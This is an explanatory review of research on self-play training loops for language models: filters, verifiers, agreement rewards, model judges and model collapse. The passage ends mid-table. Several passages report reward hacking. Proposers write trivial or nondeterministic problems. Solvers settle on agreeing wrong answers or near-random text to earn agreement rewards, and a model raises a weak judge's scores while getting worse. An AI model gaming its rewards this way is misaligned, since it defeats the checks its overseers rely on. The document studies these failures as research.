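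The researchers repeated the experiment in a toy language with 15 operations, in which every valid expression evaluates to a single whole number. The table shows the share of test problems answered correctly.

| Filter | Proposer judged by | Solver rewarded for | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Executor | Matching executor | 0.71 | 0.61 |
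| On | Executor | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Executor | Matching executor | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Its own claim | Matching executor | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Executor | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, every run with the filter improved greatly, and every run without it collapsed. With the filter, rewarding agreement worked almost as well as rewarding checked answers. Agreement usually favoured correct answers, perhaps because right attempts at a problem with one definite answer agree with each other, while wrong ones can differ in many ways.

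Without the filter, the agreement runs failed as the earlier example suggests. Within about 200 steps, the solver's attempts agreed almost perfectly and were almost always wrong. The runs with checked answers failed because the proposer began to write programs whose output depended on side effects, on how Python displays decimals or on the random order in which it stores some data. A program like that can print something different each time, so comparing the solver's answer with one output teaches the solver very little.

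This can't happen in the toy language. Without a filter, runs with checked answers stayed near the starting score there, and only runs with the agreement reward fell below it. Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested is enough without a filter, but their toy-language results show that checking answers can prevent a collapse without one if every problem has a definite answer. The agreement reward's success also doesn't show that a loop can do without a verifier, since the executor still had to check every problem.

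Unexpectedly, judging the proposer by the executor made the collapse faster when the filter was off and the solver had the agreement reward. Pu and colleagues suggest that this led to cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver's attempts to agree on the same wrong answer.

In a further test, the filter let through a fixed share of the problems it would normally reject. At 20 percent, accuracy on output prediction was still 0.65, but at 40 percent it was 0.004. This collapse was not visible in the average over a wider range of tests, which at 40 percent was still slightly above its starting value.

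Training showed signs of trouble much earlier, which a developer tracking only test scores would have missed. When the filter let through only 5 percent, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its accuracy on training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy barely changed.

The filter prevented collapse, but learning still stalled. In the run with checked answers throughout, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, while the proposer was still producing new problems. It then learned more slowly by reusing old ones, and stopped improving after about 440 steps. Late in filtered training, fewer than 1 percent of proposed problems entered the pool. Pu and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of new problems at the right difficulty, because letting in more faulty programs did not help.

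These results come from one 4-billion-parameter model and runs of at most 700 steps. Individual runs may also vary considerably. A 5 percent leak did almost no harm when it was present from the start, but one introduced after 150 clean steps left accuracy at 0.48 at step 500, compared with 0.69 without a leak. There is no obvious reason for a later leak to do more damage, so chance may explain part of the difference. The contrast between about 0.7 and almost zero, which appeared in all seven Python runs, is much more convincing.

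### How much is there to learn from a problem?

A proposer can keep producing valid problems that teach the solver nothing. Liu and colleagues point out that Absolute Zero's proposer tends to write trivial problems such as f(x) = x. They argue that a loop keeps improving only if each round's data contains more learnable information than the last.

To define this, they consider every model P that fits within a given size and amount of computation, and choose the one that minimizes

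|P| + E[ log 1/P(X) ]

|P| is the length of the model's description, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data X with the model's help. In the best model, |P| measures the learnable information, or the reusable patterns worth storing. The second term measures what still looks random to a model of that size.

A million copies of f(x) = x contain very little learnable information and very little randomness. A million coin flips are very random but contain almost no learnable information. A varied set of programs that share a few techniques contains much more. The amount also depends on the learner, because a pattern too complex for a small model looks like noise to it.

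This also explains how a model can learn from data it produced itself, which critics of self-play often say is impossible. Such data contains no new information in the strict mathematical sense, but it can make information easier to use. A program can multiply 1,009 by 1,013 almost instantly, but recovering the factors from 1,022,117 takes more work. In the same way, a proposer can set problems that it could not solve itself, including abduction tasks, and the solver can learn a method by practising on them.

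Liu and colleagues estimated the measure by training a model on the proposer's problems. For each token, they compared the model's prediction error when it first saw the token with its error after training, then added up the differences. Induction problems contained far more learnable information than deduction or abduction problems, and stronger proposers generally produced more of it. When they ran an Absolute Zero-style loop for several rounds, the amount of learnable information fluctuated sharply instead of rising.

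The researchers recommend that developers keep the proposer and verifier improving along with the solver, give the model more parameters or thinking time as its data gets richer, and have it look for outside information when its own runs out. These proposals are sensible, but the researchers did not build a loop that combined them, and their experiments were small. They also acknowledge that learnable information may not be useful. For example, a proposer could invent a code with many rules, and the solver could learn all of them without getting better at mathematics.

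### A guide that rates the problems

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, kept their proposer focused on useful problems by giving it particular ones to work towards. They started with 3,323 theorems in Lean and a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to write Lean proofs. Each round had four steps:

1. For each theorem that the solver had not yet proved, the proposer wrote a simpler, related one.
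2. The solver made eight attempts at every theorem, old and new, and Lean checked the proofs.
3. A guide, which was another copy of the starting model, rated each new theorem for its relevance to the unsolved one and for its clarity.
4. The researchers trained the solver on its correct proofs of harder theorems, and the proposer on the product of two scores, one for difficulty and one from the guide.

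The difficulty score was zero if the solver never succeeded or if the theorem was among the easiest 30 percent. Otherwise it was 1 − r, as in Absolute Zero. Because the scores were multiplied, a hard theorem with no relevance had a total score of zero.

After 200 rounds, the model had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter version could prove in four attempts each. But the smaller model had about 1,600 attempts at each theorem, so this is weak evidence of their relative ability. A more informative comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems, which left 1,346 of them unproved. The self-play run proved almost a tenth of these. The solver's success rate in eight attempts also rose steadily, so it kept what it had learned.

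The researchers then removed parts of the method:

- **No link to unsolved theorems and no guide:** the proposer wrote plenty of difficult theorems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning.
- **No guide:** more than 80 percent of the new theorems eventually took the form "A or B or C", and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Proving any one part is enough to prove such a statement, so it can look difficult without teaching much.
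- **No training for the proposer:** the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem that the proposer wrote. AlphaProof has the same arrangement when it practises on variants of a hard problem, since the model that writes the variants doesn't learn.

The last two versions still beat ordinary reinforcement learning, but the guide made surprisingly little difference. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to their data to predict what share of the theorems each version would eventually prove, and got 67.1 percent with the guide and 65.5 percent without it. They treat differences below about 1.1 percent with caution, and this one is only slightly larger. The link to particular unsolved theorems seems to have mattered more than the guide.

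The proposer can also stop learning when the solver's attempts lose variety. With a training method similar to GRPO, the solver's attempts became so alike that it proved most theorems either every time or never. Either result gives the proposer no reward. Bailey and colleagues avoided this by training the solver only on theorems it proved in at most half of its attempts.

The guide did not come entirely from self-play. A small OpenAI model provided 2,048 examples to teach it the output format, and the researchers wrote its instructions after looking through many generated theorems for flaws. The guide also doesn't improve during training, and the researchers expect that the hardest problems will require one that learns which practice problems help.

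### Drawing problems from documents

Another way to keep problems varied is to base them on text from outside the model. In *SPICE* (2025), the proposer writes questions from a large collection of documents, and the solver attempts each one without seeing the source document. The questions can then go beyond the solver's knowledge, and the document provides a basis for the answer. *SPICE* reports better results in mathematics and general reasoning than self-play without documents.

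But documents don't guarantee varied questions. When *CasePlay* (2026) applied this method to medical case reports, the proposer kept asking about the same few points in a report. Harder questions also weren't reliably better, so rewarding difficulty could favour bad ones. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) predicts similar trouble wherever no verifier exists. A proposer tends to generate tidy, familiar tasks rather than rare and demanding ones, such as those involving subtle metaphors, and without a reliable success rate it has no good measure of how hard its tasks are.

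A source of new facts doesn't ensure that learning continues, either. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a proposer and solver that can use a search engine, but Liu and colleagues report that its performance, like R-Zero's, peaks early and then declines. They argue that a fixed collection of documents will eventually run out too, and that the proposer should look for material on whatever the solver currently gets wrong.

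### Starting from random weights

All these loops begin with a pretrained language model, so it is hard to tell how much the model learns from self-play itself. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with two small networks with random weights. The generator writes programs in a minimal programming language, and a computer runs them to produce sequences of bytes. The learner trains to predict each next byte. Neither network trains on text, images or any other data from the real world.

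The generator can't simply earn a reward for sequences that are hard to predict, because random bytes are the hardest of all. Its reward for a program with output y is

reward = | ⟨ ∇L(y), P ⊙ δθ ⟩ |

∇L(y) gives the direction in which the output would change the learner's weights, δθ is the difference between its current weights and those from halfway through training so far, and P rescales the weights as the training algorithm does. The reward is large when a sequence builds on patterns the learner has been picking up and the learner can still learn from it. Random bytes push the weights in no consistent direction, and a sequence the learner has mastered hardly moves them.

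Within 512 rounds, the generator found programs that produced the Fibonacci sequence, powers of three and other familiar patterns. Among 164 million random programs, the researchers found simple arithmetic sequences but none of the other patterns.

They then tested the learner on real data it had not been trained on. With more self-play, it got steadily better at predicting text, images, speech, music and DNA. It could also work out simple tasks, such as reversing a string or adding two numbers, from a few examples. Learners trained on random programs improved much more slowly. A third method, which used human-designed artificial grammars, did better on text and code but worse on images, music and speech.

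Self-play also reduced the amount of real data needed in later training. A network starting from random weights took 588 million bytes of real data to reach its final level on a set of small images, while one that had been through self-play reached that level after 421 million. But the difference in quality between the two had narrowed considerably by the end of training, and the comparison doesn't count the computation used for self-play.

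The researchers used real text and DNA data to choose settings such as the learning rate, so the results for images and sound are more reliable evidence. All the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than the language models in the other experiments, so the method may not work as well in larger networks.

Even if it does, it has a limit that more computation can't remove. Cowsik and colleagues describe the learner's prediction error as

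L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

N is the size of the network, D_u is the amount of data about general patterns, such as repetition and nesting, and D_c is the amount of data about facts that happen to be true of our world. E is the error that no amount of training removes. Self-play can increase D_u and so shrink the last term, but it adds nothing to D_c, so the error from missing facts stays the same.

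A program can produce endless examples of addition, but it can't determine which drug treats which disease. A model has to get such facts from the world or from people who have studied it, and a code executor can't check whether the model's answers about them are right.

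## Can the loop keep improving without a reliable check?

If a line of models needs a verifier to accumulate knowledge, self-improvement will stay largely within games, mathematics and code, because no program can run a legal argument or a medical diagnosis to check whether it is right. The strong form of this claim is that improvements can't accumulate without a verifier, because training would preserve mistakes as readily as discoveries. The weaker form is that each round of training needs some signal that is better than the model's first answer. An incomplete test suite, a vote among the model's own attempts or a second model acting as judge might then be enough, as long as it remains more reliable than the model it trains.

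### When judging is easier than answering

The weaker claim leaves room for a model to act as its own judge, if it can recognise a good answer more reliably than it can produce one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this ability as the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the answers the judge accepts − accuracy of all the answers

Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and is right 40 times. It then judges its own answers and accepts 30 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. Of the 45 accepted answers, 67 percent are right, compared with 40 percent of all the answers, a gap of 27 percentage points. If it had accepted three quarters of the right answers and of the wrong ones, the accepted answers would still be 40 percent right, and training on them would teach the model nothing about correctness.

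The researchers measured the gap for several families of models, using known answers to score the results. The table shows some of their figures for Qwen2 models judging their own answers.

| Task | Model size (parameters) | Accuracy | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 72 billion | 8.8% | 17.0 |
| Trivia questions | 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 |
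| Trivia questions | 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 |

Checking a Sudoku grid only requires looking for repeated numbers, but only the largest models did it well enough to improve their own results. Filtering out the answers they judged wrong helped those models considerably, nearly tripling the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter one. On trivia, filtering didn't raise any model's accuracy by even one point. A model that has learned the wrong capital for a country will give that answer and then accept it, so judging its own answers adds almost no new information.

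Song and colleagues also had models judge each other. The gap grew with a more capable judge and shrank with a more capable writer, whose mistakes were harder to spot. If a lineage keeps the same judge, that judge should therefore become less useful as the models improve.

Replacing the judge with the newest model doesn't solve this. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen1.5 models on school maths solutions that the models themselves had accepted. The gap fell to almost zero within two or three rounds, at least as quickly for the 72-billion-parameter model as for the 7-billion one. The share of problems solved at least once in many attempts also fell, perhaps because the models rejected some of their rare correct answers.

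After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero still played much better with search than with its network alone. Improving the network also made the search stronger, and the rules of Go determined who won each game. A model that judges its own work has no such outside check, so the mistakes it can't recognise remain after it has learned to avoid the others.

### How wrong can a verifier be?

Even ordinary verifiers make mistakes. If the answer key for a maths problem has (6 − e²)/(6e²), a program that compares text will reject 1/e² − 1/6, although the two are equal. Test suites can make the opposite mistake and accept a program with a bug that no test covers. What counts as a mistake also depends on what the reward is for. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, points out that a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false acceptance if the reward is meant to reflect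 valid reasoning.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked how many such errors reinforcement learning can tolerate. Their answer depends on one number:

J = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

A verifier that accepts 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones has a J of 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that accepts answers at random has a J of 0.

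GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a problem are right. With this verifier, the average reward is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.50, so right attempts get an average advantage of +0.70 and wrong ones get −0.70. A perfect verifier would give +1 and −1. The verifier's errors slow learning here, but training still pushes the model in the right direction.

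Rad and colleagues express this as a rate of change. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, then in their simplest model

dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · p² · (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong answers become steadily rarer when J is above 0 and come to dominate when it is below 0. At exactly 0, training favors neither right nor wrong answers. The factors p² and (1 − p)² make learning slow when the model is nearly always wrong or nearly always right. Given unlimited training, any verifier with a J above 0 would lead to the same result as a perfect one. The researchers tested this by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model that was learning to write Python. Its accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

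Training is limited in practice, so the speed of improvement matters too. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. In their main experiment, they took each group of attempts and, with some probability, reversed every test result in it. When that probability is 20 percent, the model trains in the right direction four times out of five and in exactly the opposite direction once, so the average signal is 0.8 − 0.2, or 60 percent of its normal strength.

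Without noise, the model's score on 90 new problems rose from 0.49 to 0.89. The final score was within 1 percentage point of that with up to 20 percent noise, about 2 points lower with 30 percent, and substantially lower with 40 percent. Some of these differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the results at 20 percent noise are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues therefore don't claim a general threshold.

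The pattern of errors mattered as well as their number. With 10 percent noise, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.891 when the researchers reversed the results of whole groups of attempts, and to 0.864 when they reversed the results of individual attempts. Reversing one attempt's results changes its ranking against the others, and GRPO uses that ranking to train the model. The comparison includes only two runs with noise on individual attempts.

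### Consistent mistakes are worse than random ones

Both studies mostly used random errors, and a verifier that consistently accepts one kind of wrong answer could be much more harmful. Suppose the verifier with a J of 0.7 always accepts a trick that appears in one wrong answer in ten, but accepts only 11 percent of the other wrong answers. Overall it still accepts 20 percent of wrong answers. But the trick earns an average reward of 1, while a right answer earns 0.9, so enough training would favour the trick. As the other mistakes disappear, the trick makes up a growing share of the wrong answers. When it accounts for all of them, J is 0.9 − 1, or −0.1.

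Rad and colleagues allow for acceptance rates that change during training. But a developer who measured J only at the start would get 0.7 and expect training to succeed. The danger grows as the model improves, because a model that explores more widely is more likely to find the trick.

Real test suites seem less dangerous than this example, at least in short runs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) followed models from three families as they trained on tests that sometimes accepted wrong programs. Wrong programs did not take over, which is what Rad and colleagues' theory predicts for a positive J. Their share declined in one family and stayed about the same in the other two, even when the researchers doubled the length of training. However, close to half of the leaked reward went to programs with real bugs, and these cases were concentrated in tasks that the researchers could identify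 without running any code. Developers could use such a method to find and repair the weakest tests before training.

### Voting on a fixed set of problems

An agreement reward needs no answer key, but it can fail when the model invents its own problems, because those problems may be faulty. Fixed sets of sound problems provide a cleaner test of the reward.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three such sets. For each problem, the model wrote 32 solutions, and a solution earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched the most common one. The researchers then tested the model on three maths contests, scoring it against the real answers.

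The model's peak accuracy was roughly double that of the starting model, whichever of the three sets it had trained on. With two of the sets, it matched the peak accuracy of training with real answers. With the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems, it reached about 75 percent of the final accuracy of training with real answers.

When wrong answers are spread over many different values, a vote among several attempts is often better than a single attempt, and training on the winning answer makes the first attempt about as good as the vote. The model improved for hundreds of steps without a verifier, which is evidence against the strong claim that improvement requires one.

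On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while training with real answers kept producing gradual gains. At 16 problems per step, the model had trained on only about a third to a half of the set by its peak. After the collapse, it wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This maximizes the reward, which depends on how often the model's attempts agree. A model whose attempts agree 60 percent of the time gets an average reward of 0.6, while one that always answers "1" gets a reward of 1 on every problem. Its perfect agreement is useless to anyone else, like the private conventions that copies of a Hanabi program share.

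Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay the collapse:

- **Stopping early.** They held back 1 percent of the problems, about 174, with their real answers. Accuracy on these showed when to stop.
- **Fixing the votes.** The starting model voted once on every problem, and training used those answers throughout. The model was much more stable and did about as well as with constantly updated votes.
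- **Using easier problems.** They trained on only the easiest third of DAPO. The model kept improving over three passes and reached about the same accuracy as ordinary training on the whole set. Choosing the problems by how strongly the attempts agreed worked too, and needed no answer key.

Early stopping relies on a small outside check. Fixed votes worked, and updating them didn't help. Updating should have helped if later models had been much better voters, so most of the useful information in the votes was probably there at the start, and the loop passed on that one improvement without building on it.

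### What predicts the collapse

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why. Let p be the probability of the most common answer. If one update went all the way to the best policy for the current votes, the new probability would be

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / ( p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p )

where β is the penalty for moving away from the current model. With β set to 1, an answer that starts at 40 percent rises to 64, 83 and then 93 percent in three updates. Real updates move only part of the way, but in the same direction. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right.

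He and colleagues also prove that, if the winning answer never changes, the model ends up giving only that answer, and the solutions leading to it keep their relative proportions. The loop therefore has the same result as filtering the starting model's solutions, using the first vote instead of a verifier to decide which to keep. The proof assumes that the winner's probability rises at every step, but a probability can keep rising and still level off below 1, so the experiments are better evidence of what happens in practice.

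In those experiments, Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained on DAPO with rewards based on either votes or real answers. Training with votes did as well or better at first, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. He et al. varied four training settings across five kinds of reward, and nearly every run eventually got worse. The most stable settings they found delayed collapse considerably, but it still came after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

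Four of the five rewards were for confidence instead of agreement, and some of them failed in different ways. One was the probability of the whole text, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 and a 100-token answer scores 0.00003, so the model learned to write very short answers. Two others rewarded low average uncertainty per token, and the model learned to repeat itself because repeated text is easy to predict.

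He and colleagues argue that the best predictor of the outcome is whether the starting model tends to be confident when it is right. They trained the model separately on each of 25 maths problems, using one of the confidence rewards. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial answer, right or wrong. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

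In a further experiment, training the model on problems it mostly got wrong still led it to answer two other problems correctly. But the same two had changed from wrong to right before, so they were especially likely to benefit from any increase in confidence. Strengthening a wrong answer to one problem can therefore help on another, but this experiment doesn't measure how often that happens.

He and colleagues suggest using the collapse to choose a starting model. A model that lasts longer under an agreement reward before collapsing should also gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning, so a developer could compare models with a short run that needs no answer key. They also find that training on very small sets of problems prevents collapse. Shafayat and colleagues saw this when they trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model soon settled on one answer per problem, and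 once all its attempts agreed, it had nothing more to learn from the reward.

Much of this evidence comes from Qwen models doing mathematics, which may make methods without answer keys look more effective than they are. Plesner and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that Qwen models can improve at maths even with incorrect rewards, and a later rebuttal. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) adds that some gains may come from test problems in the training data, and that it is still unsettled when such training works. The early gains might be smaller with other models, although this wouldn't explain the collapse.

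### When another model is the judge

Voting requires short answers that a program can compare, so it won't work for essays or legal advice. For these, developers often use a language model as the judge, sometimes with a rubric, which is a list of criteria to mark one by one. A rubric for medical advice might include mentioning a dangerous drug interaction and telling the patient when to seek urgent care. Narrow criteria like these are easier to judge than overall quality, but an answer can meet every criterion and still include a harmful error that nobody thought to list.

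To find out what training with a judge does, researchers need a better grader than the judge to score the final result. Plesner and colleagues worked on code, so they could use tests. During training, they replaced the test runner with a language model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass, much as a judge marks the criteria in a rubric. They then scored the trained models by running the tests on their programs.

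| Verifier during training | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| Real tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Judge with 30 billion parameters | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Judge with 4 billion parameters | 0.704 | 0.652 |

With the large judge, the model did nearly as well as with real tests. With the small judge, it peaked early and then got worse, while the judge's scores for its programs went up. A developer who saw only those scores would have thought training was going well. Both judges accepted more than 90 percent of correct results, but a smaller share of the results the small judge accepted were correct.

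Each judge was used in only one run, and the judges differed in more than their error rates. Still, the results fit Song and colleagues' finding that a judge needs to be strong relative to the model it judges, since the model in training had 8 billion parameters. The results may not carry over to writing, medicine or law. Plesner and colleagues warn that predicting test results may produce different errors from grading against a rubric. Code also has an exact answer that a good judge can work out.

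Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) applied self-play to open-ended tasks in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct play a competitive game against itself, with no new training data, and report that it improved more at following difficult instructions than it did with methods that used data. How much this result means depends heavily on the grader. On a test like AlpacaEval, where a language model picks the better of two answers, a higher score can mean better answers or just answers that language models tend to pick. Human graders who had no part in the training, or tasks with checkable instructions such as a word limit, would help distinguish the two.

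The title of *Test-Time Self-Play: Scaling without a Verifier* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) also overstates the method's independence from verifiers. The method trained a model for one difficult programming problem at a time without checking its answers to that problem. Instead, the model trained on easier, related problems written by a proposer. If the target involved finding the greatest common divisor of K numbers in a list, a practice problem might ask for the largest number that divides at least K of them.

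The proposer created each practice problem by writing a program that solved it, then a matching description. A Python interpreter ran the program to produce the correct outputs, and the solver earned a reward only if its own program produced the same outputs. The proposer earned the highest reward when the solver succeeded about half the time. The loop therefore had a strict verifier for the practice problems but none for the target.

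The researchers did the final grading with LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with tests. With no filtering of the submitted programs, the method raised the average share of correct programs by 35 percentage points. The researchers had chosen problems that the starting model, Qwen3-8B, solved at least once in 512 attempts but less than 70 percent of the time. The method failed when the model almost never found a correct answer. The gain is good evidence that exact checks on easy problems can help with harder ones that nobody can check. It may depend on the easy and hard problems being similar, since practice on checkable legal puzzles might do little to improve advice to a real client.

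### What happens with no selection at all

Votes and judges are imperfect, but they select among the model's outputs. If each generation instead imitates an unfiltered sample of its predecessor's text, quality and variety can decline over time. This effect is known as model collapse. Shafayat and colleagues describe it as well established, citing Shumailov and colleagues (2024) among other studies.

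Models trained on their predecessors' writing can lose rare topics by chance. Suppose one human text in 1,000 is about a rare disease, and each model trains on 1,000 texts written by the one before. Even if the first model copies the human proportions exactly, there is a 37 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of its 1,000 texts mentions the disease. If two do, the next model will write about the disease twice as often. The share drifts up and down, but once it reaches zero it stays there, because later models have no examples to learn from. Larger samples slow the process, but even rarer topics can still disappear. Errors can also build up, since each model trains on its predecessor's mistakes.

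Keeping human data in the training set prevents much of the loss. If one of the original 1,000 human texts is about a particular disease, and those 1,000 texts make up half of every training set, at least one text in 2,000 will always be about that disease. The human texts also keep pulling the model back towards what people wrote, if not always towards the truth.

Filtering mainly deals with errors. Song and colleagues describe a reliable verifier as one of the most effective ways to prevent collapse, because it removes bad outputs before the next model trains on them. But a verifier that accepts every correct text equally can't bring back correct texts that the model no longer writes. Ordinary RLVR similarly loses rare solutions even when every reward is correct. A lineage therefore probably needs both a filter to remove errors and older data to preserve variety.

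The collapse under agreement rewards happens because the model learns to exploit a flawed reward. In model collapse, no reward is involved, and variety disappears by chance. Shafayat and colleagues consider it an open question how far findings about model collapse apply to reinforcement learning, which doesn't train the model to imitate its own text directly.

### Simulators and experiments as slower checks

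Answers to some problems can be checked with little computation even without an answer key. He and colleagues give the example of integration. Finding a formula for an integral can be very hard, but a program can test a proposed formula by computing its slope at a number of points and comparing it with the original function. They recommend building loops around checks like this, including compilers, proof assistants and scientific simulators, and argue that such checks stay reliable as the model improves.

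A proof checker is reliable because it applies the same exact rules to every proof. A simulator is less reliable because it only approximates the world. Suppose a simulator of bridge designs calculates the load on each beam but leaves out metal fatigue. Ordinary designs may still be safe because engineers leave a margin. A model with millions of attempts will tend to remove that margin, since doing so never lowers its score. This makes a consistent omission like metal fatigue more harmful than random error.

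Experiments test designs in the real world, but they are slow. DeepSeek's R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million attempts. A laboratory that could test 1,000 designs a day would need almost 15 years to check that many. A clinical trial may take several years to produce one result, and by then the model that proposed the treatment could be many generations out of date. The result would still be useful for training that model's successors.

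A sensible arrangement would check most attempts with a simulator and a small sample with experiments. The sample would show whether the simulator still accepts good designs more often than bad ones, much as Shafayat and colleagues used 174 labelled problems to decide when to stop. Random measurement errors should do limited harm. A test that always favours the same kind of wrong result is more dangerous, and repeating it won't reveal the mistake.

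### Ranking fields by how well they can be checked

The table ranks fields roughly by how cheaply and exactly a program or person can check an answer.

| Field | Usual check | Time per check | What it can miss | Progress shown by these loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | Rules | Almost none | Weaknesses that never come up in play | Far beyond human play |
| Formal mathematics | Proof checker | Usually seconds | A formal statement that differs from the intended one | Olympiad problems, and probably some open ones |
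| Maths with known answers | Comparison with a key | Almost none | Wrong reasoning | Large gains on contests |
| Programming | Tests | Seconds to hours | Bugs that no test covers | Large gains on contests, less on big projects |
| Engineering and physical science | Simulator | Seconds to days | Whatever the simulator leaves out | Unclear |
| Laboratory science and medicine | Experiment or trial | Days to years | Chance results, rare or late effects | Unclear |
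| Writing, law and advice | Human or model judge | Seconds to hours | Errors that persuade the judge | Some gains, hard to grade |

Formal mathematics ranks above maths with known answers because it checks every step, even though comparing a final answer with the known one is faster. The word "probably" is needed because OpenAI and other developers have not disclosed enough about how they trained the models behind the recent proofs.

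Progress broadly follows this order, which supports the weaker claim. But better checks may not be the only reason. Developers have also put a great deal of effort into mathematics and code, and their pretrained models have already been trained on a lot of both. A fairer comparison would be to train the same model in two fields that its pretraining covered equally well, with the same number of problems in each but a better check in one.

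A field can also move up the table, as mathematical proof did when DeepMind had problems translated into Lean for AlphaProof. For medicine or engineering, the equivalent might be a simulator that researchers have tested against many real experiments. Building one would take years of work outside the training loop, and the model's own outputs could not show whether the simulator was accurate.

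## How does a single lineage compare with human cumulative culture?

People have never had an exact check on medicines or bridge designs either, yet they have built up a great deal of medical and engineering knowledge through cumulative culture, in which each generation keeps what earlier ones learned and adds to it. A line of AI models can also accumulate knowledge this way, but it differs from human culture in how faithfully it copies knowledge, where new variants come from, what selects among them, and what it loses when it restarts. These differences bear on whether AI could build up a large body of knowledge without a society the size of ours.

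### Why numbers matter to people

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that human inventiveness depends less on clever individuals than on how many people learn from each other. He and Michael Muthukrishna call such a network a collective brain. In their account, inventions come mostly from lucky accidents, small improvements and new combinations of existing ideas. A society invents more when more people are in contact, when they copy each other more accurately, and when they differ more in what they know and try.

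Henrich published a simple model of this in 2004. In each generation, N learners try to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, typically by an amount α, but their results vary with a spread β, so occasionally somebody does better than the original. The next generation copies whoever did best. On average, the best skill changes by

change = −α + β · (0.577 + ln N)

Suppose α is 7 and β is 1. With 100 learners, the best skill falls by about 1.8 per generation, because even the best copy is worse than the original. With 10,000 learners, it rises by about 2.8. It stays level with about 616 learners. Henrich used the model to explain why people in Tasmania, cut off from mainland Australia by rising seas, seem to have lost bone tools and other technologies. Some archaeologists dispute this explanation.

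A developer can copy a model's weights exactly, which makes α zero, so a lineage doesn't need a large population just to keep what it has. It can also easily make many attempts, but the gain grows only with the logarithm of their number, N, while it grows in direct proportion to their spread, β. A million attempts with a spread of 1 give a gain of 14.4, while 1,000 attempts with a spread of 3 give 22.5. One model's attempts all come from the same policy, so a million of them may differ less than the attempts of 1,000 people with different training and experience.

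The formula describes skill at a single task, so it is only a rough guide to a whole body of knowledge. It also assumes that learners can tell who did best, which in a training loop depends on how accurate the verifier is.

### Copying knowledge into a changed network

Exact copying is harder when the network itself has to change. OpenAI faced this problem with OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2. Two teams of five compete in each game, and each player makes about 20,000 decisions. The program learned by self-play, playing 80 percent of its games against its latest version and 20 percent against older ones.

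*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained over ten months. During that time, the researchers enlarged the network and gave it new information and actions, while the game's publisher kept changing the rules. To avoid restarting training after each change, they edited the network so that it kept its skill, a process they called surgery.

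Suppose one unit in a network computes y = 2x and the next layer computes z = 3y, so the output is 6x. The researchers add a second unit with a random incoming weight, such as 0.7, and an outgoing weight of 0. The output becomes 3 × 2x + 0 × 0.7x, which is still 6x. The larger network plays exactly as before, but further training can change the 0 to a more useful weight.

This trick didn't work for every change. When the researchers expanded the network's main memory layer from 2,048 to 4,096 units, setting the new weights to zero would have made the new units identical, and training could never have changed that. They instead used small random weights, as large as possible without noticeably weakening the program's play.

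The researchers had to introduce new actions gradually. One was "buyback", which immediately revives a dead hero. When they gave the program control of buyback all at once, it used the action badly and then adapted its whole strategy to games in which everyone did the same. They got better results by slowly raising the share of training games with the new action from 0 to 100 percent.

After more than twenty surgeries, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none in April 2019. The match allowed only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

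### What a restart loses

The researchers then trained a new agent, called Rerun, from random weights, using the final version of the game and network. The table gives computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
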